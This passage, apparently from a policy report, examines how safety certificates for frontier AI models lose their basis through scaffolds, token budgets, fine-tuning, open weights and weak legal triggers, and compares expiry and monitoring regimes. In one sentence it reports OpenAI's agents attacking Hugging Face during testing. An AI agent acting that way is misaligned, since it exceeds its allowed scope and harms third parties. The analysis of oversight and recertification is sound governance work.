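| A university moves the product from its history students to its virology students | In force | In force | In force | Ended |

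A company that wants its certificate to last will prefer a narrow one, such as one that covers only the model's weights. But weights do nothing until someone runs them with software, so testers always test a combination. The certifier can limit the certificate to the software used in testing, but that gives little assurance about the weights with other software. The alternative is to certify that the weights are safe with any software anyone might add, which no test can show directly.

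The hypothetical certificate for version 3.1 covers the whole product, so adding the new research tool ended it. A certificate covering only the weights and filters would have remained valid, even though customers would have had the same tool.

### Losing a basis without a new model

Suppose the laboratory was right about version 3.1 in March. Its certificate can still lose its basis in four ways.

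Better elicitation brings out more of what the certified system could already do. For example, after certification, researchers might discover that the model plans experiments far better when told to check each step. Further training, such as fine-tuning on solved laboratory problems, makes the model itself more capable. New tools or surrounding software can let the model read recent papers or divide a job among several copies without any change to its weights. Changes in the outside world can also make an unchanged system more dangerous. DNA suppliers might stop checking their orders, or a journal might publish a step that the model couldn't work out.

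None of these means the March statement was false when it was made, but a missed capability does. If methods that testers knew in March would have revealed the danger, the certificate never had a sound basis, and readers have reason to doubt the laboratory's other certificates too. Someone can distinguish a missed capability from better elicitation by rerunning the tests on an archived copy of version 3.1, using only methods known in March. If the dangerous ability appears, the laboratory missed it. It is less clear whether the laboratory missed it if the method was public in March but hardly anyone had tried it.

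### The compute-equivalent gain

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such gains on a single scale. Their term "post-training enhancement" includes prompting methods and tools as well as fine-tuning. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much training compute a model would need to perform as well without the enhancement.

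In a 2021 study by Cobbe and colleagues, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a verifier, a copy of the model trained to judge solutions, picked the best. This method beat a model with 175 billion parameters and no verifier, which had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. The method therefore improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did. Training the verifier took about 0.05 per cent of the compute used to train the original model, although each answer then took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

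Other enhancements were cheaper to run. Teaching a model to use a web browser gave a gain of more than 13 on a set of factual questions, for about 0.01 per cent of the training compute and no extra running cost. Asking a model to think step by step needed no training and gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, at about ten times the running cost. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed gave gains above 5, and fine-tuning usually took less than 1 per cent of the original compute. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000. Far more people can afford these sums than can afford to train a frontier model.

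These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models are several generations old, and the researchers took the results from other papers instead of running experiments. Enhancements also tend to help with a narrow range of tasks, whereas more training compute helps with most. Some of the largest gains may come from benchmarks on which extra training compute hardly helps. The estimate for step-by-step thinking was much lower with data from other models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) applies the same measure to training methods but lets the gain vary with the amount of compute, so a gain measured on a small model may not predict the gain on a frontier model.

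### More recent measurements

Researchers now more often measure gains directly. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave unchanged models much larger budgets of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. The models could also submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a medical benchmark, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added about 0.3 points. Scores on software engineering tasks also improved little beyond the budgets that testers usually allow.

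The cybersecurity result is more worrying for a certifier. All ten models that attempted 71 hacking exercises were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The models were told whether they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because hackers usually find out whether a break-in has worked. Newer models also tended to make better use of large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate the capabilities of each new model by more than it did for the previous one.

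The scaffold, the program that organises a model's work, can matter as much as the budget. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 points. A software fault had spoiled some runs, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. One scaffold had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the difference. Starace had predicted that the more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results didn't support this.

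*Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is a claim about a test configuration unless it includes the elicitation conditions. A certificate should therefore state the token budget, scaffold and tools behind each score. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a higher score later comes from a better model or from better testing.

### One model, two harnesses

A September 2026 comparison shows how much the harness, the software connecting a model to a test, can change the model's score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

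With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses use the "high" setting, the gap is wider, at 54.8 against 99.9 per cent. The better run also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000, so the gain didn't come from spending more on computation.

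OpenAI had already seen a similar gain with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised that model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it was already using both features in its products. A certifier who had tested only with the Standard harness would have tested a weaker system than customers could use. That would be a missed capability, because the better settings were available at the time.

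Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

Someone other than the developer may also find software that makes a model more capable. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 per cent with the company's own harness and 30.16 per cent without it. The claim deserves caution because the company is describing its own product and the two scores may not come from the same games.

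These results don't show that a harness can make a model dangerous. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the Standard harness is deliberately minimal, so part of the gap comes from its limitations. Better memory probably helps most in long tasks where early discoveries matter later, such as a cyberattack on a company's network, and the hacking results of McFadyen and colleagues fit this pattern. It might do very little to improve a single answer about a pathogen. Still, the comparison shows that a low score on one harness is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, so a certifier needs to test dangerous tasks with the best software an attacker could get.

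### Using up a safety margin

Certifiers can account for later capability gains by requiring a model to stay some distance below the danger threshold. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer, meaning that protective measures start at a lower capability level than the one currently considered hazardous.

Suppose experts set the threshold at 50 per cent on a set of laboratory-planning tasks. The model scores 30 per cent, so its certificate states a margin of 20 points. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 12 points on this test. The model would then reach the threshold with about 46 times as much training compute (10^(20/12)).

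In August someone publishes a fine-tuning method with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. It adds 12 × log₁₀(5), or about 8 points, which raises the score to 38. In November a new scaffold with a gain of 10 adds another 12 points. The score is now just over 50 and the margin is gone, although neither enhancement alone would have used it up.

This assumes that the gains multiply, making the two enhancements together equivalent to 5 × 10 = 50 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task overlap. If these two were together equivalent to only 30 times the compute, the score would be about 48, still uncomfortably close.

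Buhl and colleagues stated part of their margin as an amount of further training compute. But fine-tuning that takes less than 1 per cent of the original compute can improve a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. The compute a change takes is therefore a poor way for a certifier to measure how much margin it uses.

The starting score can also be too low. If testers measured the 30 per cent with a small token budget, and a larger one adds 12 points, as it did on average for FrontierMath, the real margin is less than half what it appeared to be. A certifier could check the score against the best scores that other models with similar training compute reach after fine-tuning, which *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tries to estimate. If the best of them scored 45, the certifier should assume that this model could reach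 45 too.

Changes outside the model can also reduce the margin by lowering the threshold. If DNA suppliers stopped checking orders, a weaker model could do serious harm, and experts might lower the threshold to 40. That would halve the margin without any change in the model's score.

Some developers say they plan for improvements in the tools used with their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one as saying that it tests its models with the tools and scaffolds an attacker might use, and that it considers whether automated AI research could produce further enhancements. The assessment gave the developer only 25 per cent on this point and asked for more detail about how it accounts for such enhancements.

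The drawback of a wide margin is that a certifier who requires 20 points must refuse models that score between 30 and 50, even though they are below the threshold. Models that already score above 50 have no such margin, so the developer has to keep control of their safeguards.

### When the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can respond when the margin disappears by restoring a filter, removing a tool or switching the model off. If it has published the weights, other people may have copies, and withdrawing the certificate doesn't delete those copies. Anyone with a copy can also remove the safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found that, in two families of open models, safeguards made a bigger difference to a rough measure of dangerous capability as model size increased.

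The copies are also hard to recall by law. Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order restricting a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It doesn't appear to bind someone with no ties to the developer who has already downloaded the weights and works alone. Such a person would be even harder to reach in another country.

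A certificate for published weights therefore has to support a much stronger claim. The certifier should test the model without its filters, and after fine-tuning meant to undo its refusals. The margin has to cover enhancements for as long as people might use the copies, not just for twelve months. In the worked example, a margin of 20 points lasted from March to November.

Defenders of open release can argue that outside researchers will find problems the certifier missed. They can also argue that an old model adds little danger once better ones are widely available. Both arguments have some force, but finding a problem doesn't remove it from copies that attackers hold, and the availability of better models is reassuring only if those models are safe. A weak model that falls far below the danger threshold could still qualify for certification, but it is hard to see what evidence would be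 enough for a model near the threshold.

### Two legal tests of modification

A law that requires reassessment after important changes has to specify which changes count. The July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a new feature.

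The definition names the right sort of changes but is partly circular, because a change requires a new risk assessment only if it needs one. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after enactment to write more precise criteria. Developers would also have to describe their own process for deciding whether a change meets the definition.

The European Union uses a numerical test to help decide when a company that modifies another company's AI model becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the original training compute. The threshold is meant to identify modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as Mondaq's *European Commission issues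 guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* explains. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission's test applies only to companies further down the supply chain. Changes by the original developer never create a new model under the test. It therefore determines who has a provider's duties, and a certifier that used it to decide when to retest a model would be using it for another purpose.

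The table applies both tests to changes that could undermine a certificate.

| Change | U.S. bill | European compute criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The developer adds a laboratory tool | Probably counts, as a new feature | Not met |
| The developer preserves the model's reasoning between steps | Arguable | Not met |
| A customer builds a better scaffold | Apparently doesn't count | Not met |
| A customer fine-tunes the model with 1 per cent of the original compute | Unclear, though offering fine-tuning for the first time could count | Not met |
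| The developer releases the weights | Counts if it calls for a risk assessment | Not met |
| Another company retrains the model with 40 per cent of the original compute | May count as a new model | Met |

The tool, the preserved reasoning and the scaffold leave the weights unchanged and use no training compute, so they can't meet the European criterion, however much capability they add. The bill handles the tool better, but preserved reasoning is a harder case, because customers might see it as a technical setting and the developer would be the first to judge whether it was significant. Yet preserved reasoning was one of the two features that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

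Neither definition covers the customer's scaffold, because the developer has changed nothing. For the largest developers, the bill partly fills this gap by requiring the assessor to report when new information shows that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

The Commerce Department could base its criteria on the safety margin instead of the type of change. A developer would rerun the laboratory-planning tasks before switching on a new setting, and would need a new assessment if the score rose by, say, 5 points. If a customer's scaffold produced the same rise, the developer would need a new assessment as soon as it learned of the rise.

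## Expiry, recertification and review after events

A certificate can lose its basis because the developer changes the model, or because of something that neither the developer nor the certifier controls. A certification scheme can respond in four ways. It can end every certificate on a set date, recheck certificates on a schedule, reopen them after particular events, or monitor models continuously and suspend a certificate when a condition fails.

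### Four designs

Under fixed expiry, a holder who wants another certificate must apply as if for the first time. Under renewal at intervals, the certifier repeats its checks on a schedule and extends the certificate if the model still meets the requirement. With event-triggered review, the certificate stays in force until a listed event, such as a new tool or a serious incident, requires the certifier to review the system again. With continuous monitoring and automatic lapse, software compares the system with conditions written into the certificate. If the system fails a condition, the certificate lapses without anyone deciding to withdraw it.

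| Design | Changes it deals with | Changes it misses | Who has to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Every kind, once the date comes | All of them until then | Nobody |
| Renewal at intervals | Whatever the scheduled tests can detect | Changes between checks; dangers the tests weren't built to find | The certifier |
| Review after events | Listed events, soon after someone reports them | Unlisted or unreported events; gradual improvement | Usually the developer |
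| Monitoring with automatic lapse | Changes that software can measure, often within hours | Changes outside the monitored system, such as an attacker's new prompting method | The software and the people who maintain it |

Fixed expiry puts the burden of proof on the developer, although it looks crude. When a certificate expires, the developer has to show that the model is still safe. Without an expiry date, a certifier who wanted to withdraw the certificate would need evidence that something was wrong, and the developer could dispute it.

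### How long a certificate stays valid

A simple model shows how much the interval matters. Suppose that changes which invalidate a certificate arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and that the certifier reassesses the model every T years. The chance that no such change has arrived t years after an assessment is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the certificate is valid:

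(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

| Time between assessments | One invalidating change a year | Four a year | Twelve a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 96% | 85% | 63% |
| Three months | 88% | 63% | 32% |
| Six months | 79% | 43% | 17% |
| One year | 63% | 25% | 8% |
| Four years | 25% | 6% | 2% |

The rates are invented, so these figures are only illustrative. With four changes a year, the certifier would have to reassess the model about every nine days to keep the certificate valid 95 per cent of the time. The hypothetical certificate for version 3.1 is based on two months of adversarial testing, so even a full reassessment every quarter would keep the testers busy for two months out of three.

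In the model, one change invalidates the certificate completely, and nobody notices before the next assessment. Each assessment takes no time and finds every problem, and the developer fixes them all at once. The model also has changes arriving at a steady average rate, but real developers choose when to release. A company that saved its updates for renewal day, and let the certifier test them first, would never invalidate its certificate, while one that added a new tool the day after each renewal would hold a certificate that was almost never valid.

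### European validity periods and update duties

The EU AI Act allows long intervals between recertifications. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, a certificate can last up to five years for AI covered by existing EU product laws, and up to four for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. Certificates are issued by notified bodies, the certifiers that EU governments designate to assess high-risk AI systems, and these bodies must reassess a system before extending its certificate.

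With four invalidating changes a year, a four-year certificate would be valid 6 per cent of the time. This calculation is harsh on the Act, because a system built for one purpose probably changes less often than a frontier model. Certifiers also have to act before expiry if they find that a system no longer meets the requirements. But the Act's validity periods would be far too long for frontier models.

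Europe's arrangements for the most powerful general-purpose models are closer to what frontier certification would need, although they don't involve a certificate. Developers can sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for meeting some of their duties under the Act. Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include:

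- One of the listed conditions has come true.
- Further training, new tools or more computation per answer have materially changed what the model can do.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- Researchers have found much better ways of testing models, or reasons to doubt the original tests.

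This covers most of the ways a certificate can lose its basis, including some that leave the model unchanged. If the developer deliberately changes a model in one of these ways, it must finish a new assessment before offering the changed version to customers. For other causes, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the assessment after becoming aware of them.

The code also requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, unless the model hasn't changed, the developer will release a more capable one within a month, or the model counts as about as safe as, or safer than, an accepted reference model. The six-month rule may stop applying to an older model once the developer's newer ones are more capable, even if many people still use it.

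### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers make some updates without a new review. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application, and the agency authorises the plan together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their impact. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised such plans through all three of its main routes to market.

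Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan might be to retrain the software on images from two more makes of scanner, and to release a new version only if that version still finds at least 92 per cent of strokes in scans kept out of the training data. If a version passes, the company can supply it to hospitals without a new application. If a version finds only 91 per cent and the company releases it anyway, the company has departed from its plan. Under the December 2024 text of the guidance, this would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could seek to have it seized or ask a court for an injunction.

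The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a few changes, each specific enough to test. All must keep the device within its intended use. The rules also limit gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older device, and the comparison must use the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, without any changes the manufacturer later made under a plan.

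A certifier could approve a similar plan for version 3.1. The plan might let the company adjust its filters as long as they still stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a secret test set and the model's laboratory-planning score stays within two points of the certified score. The certifier would have more time for larger changes. But the plan couldn't cover most larger changes, because developers can rarely specify a new model's abilities in advance, and a general-purpose model has no single intended use to stay within.

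### Airworthiness directives

A US type certificate normally has no expiry date. The FAA uses airworthiness directives to deal with dangers that emerge later. These are binding orders to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, engine or part. The agency issues one when it finds such a condition and expects it to exist or develop in other products of the same design. A directive may require an inspection within a certain number of flight hours, a new part or a limit on how crews fly the aircraft. Nobody may operate an aircraft that doesn't comply. The FAA used directives to ground the 787 and to require its redesigned battery.

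The type certificate normally stays in force, so the regulator can deal with one fault without rejecting the whole design. A failure in one aircraft can also lead to fixes that protect passengers on all the others of the same design. Manufacturers and airlines both have to report certain failures, which gives the FAA more than one source of information.

An AI regulator could issue similar orders, such as to remove a tool or to test for a newly discovered attack within a week. Developers might comply faster than airlines do, because they can change every copy they host at once, whereas mechanics have to work on each aircraft. The European code partly provides for this kind of shared warning by treating an incident with a similar model as a reason to update a report. But directives mostly depend on someone noticing and reporting a fault. Aircraft crews have good reason to report smoke in the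 cabin, but an attacker who finds a better way to get pathogen instructions out of a model will want to keep it secret.

### When developers retest their models

Several developers have set their own rules for retesting. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the rules that companies had published by December 2025.

| Developer | When it retests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (policy since replaced) | After a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation |
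| OpenAI | When a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
| Google DeepMind | When a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| Microsoft | During and after initial training, before deployment, and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold |
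| Amazon | Before any major update that could meaningfully increase capabilities |

Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computation. Anthropic used calendar time for fine-tuning and elicitation because it had no precise way to measure their effect. Six months was a sensible substitute, but it may have been too long, because a single enhancement like most of those that Davidson and colleagues reviewed could use up a fourfold allowance of effective compute much sooner. Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026.

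Naver, a South Korean internet company, suggests using the amount of computing as an indicator of a model's performance, but this would not reflect the addition of a new tool. Google DeepMind's commitment to reassess a model ends when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one, which leaves much the same gap for older models as the European code does.

Unless a retest is due on a set date, the company decides whether it has to retest. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies.

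### Findings that lapse when their assumptions fail

Brundage and colleagues want to take some of this discretion away from developers. Each certificate would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model, and would define which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation. Somebody would keep a current record of those conditions, and after a material change the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the certifier had reviewed it. They call this live certification and give short validity periods as an alternative.

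How often something is checked would depend on how quickly it changes. A company's governance and safety culture change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. Each training run, release or incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would cover what can change from day to day, such as the system's settings and how it behaves for customers.

Software could confirm every hour that the company is running the files the laboratory tested and that nobody has added a tool to version 3.1. Weekly samples could show whether the filters still stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests. But a person would have to find out whether DNA suppliers still screen their orders, or whether someone has published a better way of prompting the model. If nobody has that job, the certificate will stay in force even after an assumption it depends on has failed.

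Automatic lapse can also be too sensitive. Suppose the monitoring software checks 50 measurements a day, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm. That makes about 18 false alarms a year. If each suspended the certificate for three days, customers could lose the model for nearly two months a year even though nothing was wrong with it. Brundage and colleagues warn against over-reacting to changes, and acknowledge that, unlike in financial auditing, nobody has yet agreed how big a change in capability should trigger recertification. But a certifier who ignores small changes may miss the point at which they add up to a large one.

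### When the developer doesn't report

Most triggers depend on what the developer notices and reports. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets short deadlines for first reports of serious incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each deadline starts when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. A developer that investigates less will therefore have fewer deadlines to meet, even if everything it reports is true.

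The code addresses this by also requiring signatories to monitor their models after release and, for most models it covers, to give independent evaluators free access. This access includes the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning. Developers normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues would add random checks of logs, as well as protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers.

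Even incomplete reporting helps. If a developer reports three out of four invalidating changes, and the certifier deals with those at once, unreported changes happen about once a year. An annual renewal then keeps the certificate valid 63 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. This estimate may overstate the safety benefit, because a company has the strongest reason to hide the changes that would make it lose the certificate. Certificates therefore still need an expiry date that doesn't depend on anyone's report, and the date should come sooner for a developer caught withholding information.

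### When renewal becomes routine

A certifier who reassesses the same model every month may start copying last month's report, and the developer may learn to prepare for the tests. If four changes a year invalidate the certificate, and each monthly check has a one-in-four chance of detecting that it is no longer valid, the certificate would be valid about 46 per cent of the time. One thorough check every six months would do almost as well, at 43 per cent, and a thorough check every quarter would do much better.

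Supporters of frequent renewal can reply that most checks don't have to be thorough. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, uses a quick assessment to pick out models that need a deeper one. The European code also has developers run light automated tests at chosen points and look further if the results call for it. This saves effort, but if the quick test can't detect the danger, nobody will run the thorough one.

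Certifiers should therefore carry out some thorough assessments whatever the quick tests show, preferably with new testers and tasks the developer hasn't seen. A supervising body could also occasionally give a certifier a model with a planted weakness. If the certifier renewed that model's certificate, the supervisor would know that the certifier's checks had become a formality.

### When many people depend on the model

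By the time a model stops meeting the requirements of its certificate, hospitals and banks may have built services on it. Withdrawing the certificate would disrupt those services immediately, to prevent a harm that might never happen. According to the European Commission, EU law requires a notified body to consider whether withdrawal is proportionate, and to leave the certificate in place if the company corrects the fault by a deadline. The company can also appeal.

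Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36*, a law firm's copy of another part of the Act, describes how certificates can stay provisionally valid after the notified body that issued them loses its designation. A national authority must first confirm that the systems pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and another notified body must take responsibility for them and finish its own assessment within 12 months. These rules reasonably avoid needless disruption when the fault is minor or lies with the certifier, but even a short period for correction might be too long if a model could help someone start an epidemic.

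The grounding of the 787 shows that a regulator can take an expensive product out of service within hours, but only about 50 of the aircraft were flying at the time. Withdrawing a widely used AI model might be more like grounding most of the world's airliners.

Smaller steps would make a certifier more willing to act. Under Anthropic's former policy, if a model's safeguards fell short of the required standard, the company could block some answers or use a less capable model for one subject. If that wasn't enough, it would replace the model with one below the danger threshold. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records might hardly notice if the model stopped answering questions about making viruses. A certificate could require the developer to rehearse such steps and to keep the last certified version ready, so that customers could return to it within a day. Returning to it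 would help if an update had caused the problem, but not if a new prompting method also worked on the older version.

If only full withdrawal would be safe, it helps to have set the conditions for it before anyone depended on the model. The certifier can then point to a rule that everybody accepted in advance, instead of defending a new decision to shut down a service that people need. A government could still overrule the certifier, and would face more pressure to do so as more people relied on the model.

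## Certifying the developer instead of the model

The evidence behind a model's certificate can stop applying when the model is updated. A certificate for the developer could last longer, because a company's staff, procedures and security usually change more slowly than its products.

In organisation-level certification, an independent body states that a company meets requirements for finding and handling risk. The company that makes version 3.1 might have to test every model before anyone uses it, let its safety team stop a release, and make its weights hard for outsiders to steal. The certificate would apply equally to version 3.2 and to models the company hasn't designed yet, but it wouldn't directly cover any list of pathogens.

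Different facts would prove the two certificates wrong. If version 3.1 gives a novice dangerous help, its certificate was mistaken or no longer holds. The company's certificate may still be sound, since competent people sometimes miss things. If an executive overrules the safety team to release a model that turns out to be harmless, that casts doubt on the company's certificate but not the model's.

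### Why assess the company

The formula for how long certificates stay valid gives a rough idea of what a certifier might gain by certifying the developer. Suppose an event that invalidates a company's certificate, such as a new chief executive disbanding the safety team, happens about once every two years. With annual reassessment, the certificate would be valid 79 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for the certificate of a model that undergoes four invalidating changes a year.

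A company can also cause harm before it has a finished model to certify, as happened when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing. A certifier that assesses companies could have asked OpenAI months earlier how it isolated the agents it tested.

Some risks hardly depend on how a model performs in tests. For example, someone who steals the weights can run the model without its filters, however well the filtered version scored. Brundage and colleagues trace risk to the interaction of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance. They would still test models, but would not treat those tests as enough.

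*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whom a law should cover. Several proposed laws identify dangerous models by training compute, usually with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Models of this kind also perform better when they use more compute before answering, which a threshold on training compute doesn't measure.

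Training compute is becoming harder to count, too. It is unclear whether to include the compute one model uses to write practice problems for another, or the compute used in training runs that fail and restart. And if a covered model designs a more efficient successor, that successor might be more capable but fall below the threshold. A company could count compute in whichever way keeps its models exempt, and regulators would have to investigate its training methods to detect this.

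Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They point out that American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies, partly because their products change quickly. A spending test could miss a company that builds a dangerous model cheaply by training it on a rival's outputs.

Their proposal is mainly about which companies a law covers, and they leave open how strict its requirements should be. But they think the requirements should often concern a developer's procedures, such as how it protects new algorithms and watches for sabotage by insiders. For now, they see the main purpose of regulation as learning how large the risks are. Reporting and inspection serve that purpose well, but a certifier needs requirements that are already settled to compare the company with.

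### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The bill the U.S. House of Representatives received in July 2026 combines the two approaches. It covers companies that train, or start to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A covered company's further duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years, including its affiliates' revenue and spending.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties, added to those above |
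|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual compliance audit; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) for continuing assessment |

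A company has to pass both financial thresholds to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. This is a serious gap, because a company that builds powerful models only for its own use may be among the hardest for outsiders to watch.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep the law from spreading to ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, but it wouldn't help if developers learned to build dangerous models with less compute. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says models built with less compute may eventually match today's frontier. It recommends that the regulator adjust the threshold as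 it becomes less reliable, and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability.

### Compliance and adequacy

An annual audit would establish whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would see unredacted records, describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. The lead auditor would have to sign the result.

Suppose the framework promises that two specialists will spend two days testing each new model through its public interface. The auditor confirms that they did this for all six models released that year, so the company has complied fully. But two days of such testing could easily miss a dangerous ability. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might rule out such a weak promise. Even so, the bill seems to let each developer choose the risk thresholds for its models.

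The IVO has the harder task of judging whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months, to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. This would make it harder for the developer to get a draft softened before the government saw it than it would be for a client under a private contract. The developer would then have 14 days to explain its response to any recommendations, and the IVO would have another week to say whether that response was adequate. All of this covers models that the company uses only internally, as well as those it sells.

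An organisation that wants an IVO licence would have to submit a plan setting out its tests and measurements, how it would prescribe corrections and check that developers made them, how its methods would keep up with the technology, and who would do the work. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach the required level of safety.

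Taken literally, that finding would be hard to justify in a field with no settled methods, so a strict official might license nobody. The duty to retain an IVO would then never begin, because it starts no earlier than a year after the first licence goes to an IVO with room for a client. A lenient official could get the system going quickly, but the licence would then provide little assurance about the IVO's methods.

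The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to meet the standard, unless it could show that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the models failed because the developer didn't make the correction.

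This rule gives an IVO a good reason to look hard for problems, which is especially important because the bill would protect it from most lawsuits. It may also encourage an IVO to recommend every precaution it can think of, because a warning could save its licence later and the rule has no penalty for needless ones. A developer that receives too many recommendations may then overlook the important ones.

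An IVO's favourable opinion would be close to a certificate, since an independent body would be signing a judgment that a legal standard had been met. But a developer could release a model without that opinion. It would have to respond to the IVO's recommendations, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for withholding records or misleading the government. The bill itself doesn't require the developer to follow the recommendations, though the Commerce Department's regulations could require some corrections.

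### Emergency orders

The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a developer on safety grounds. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

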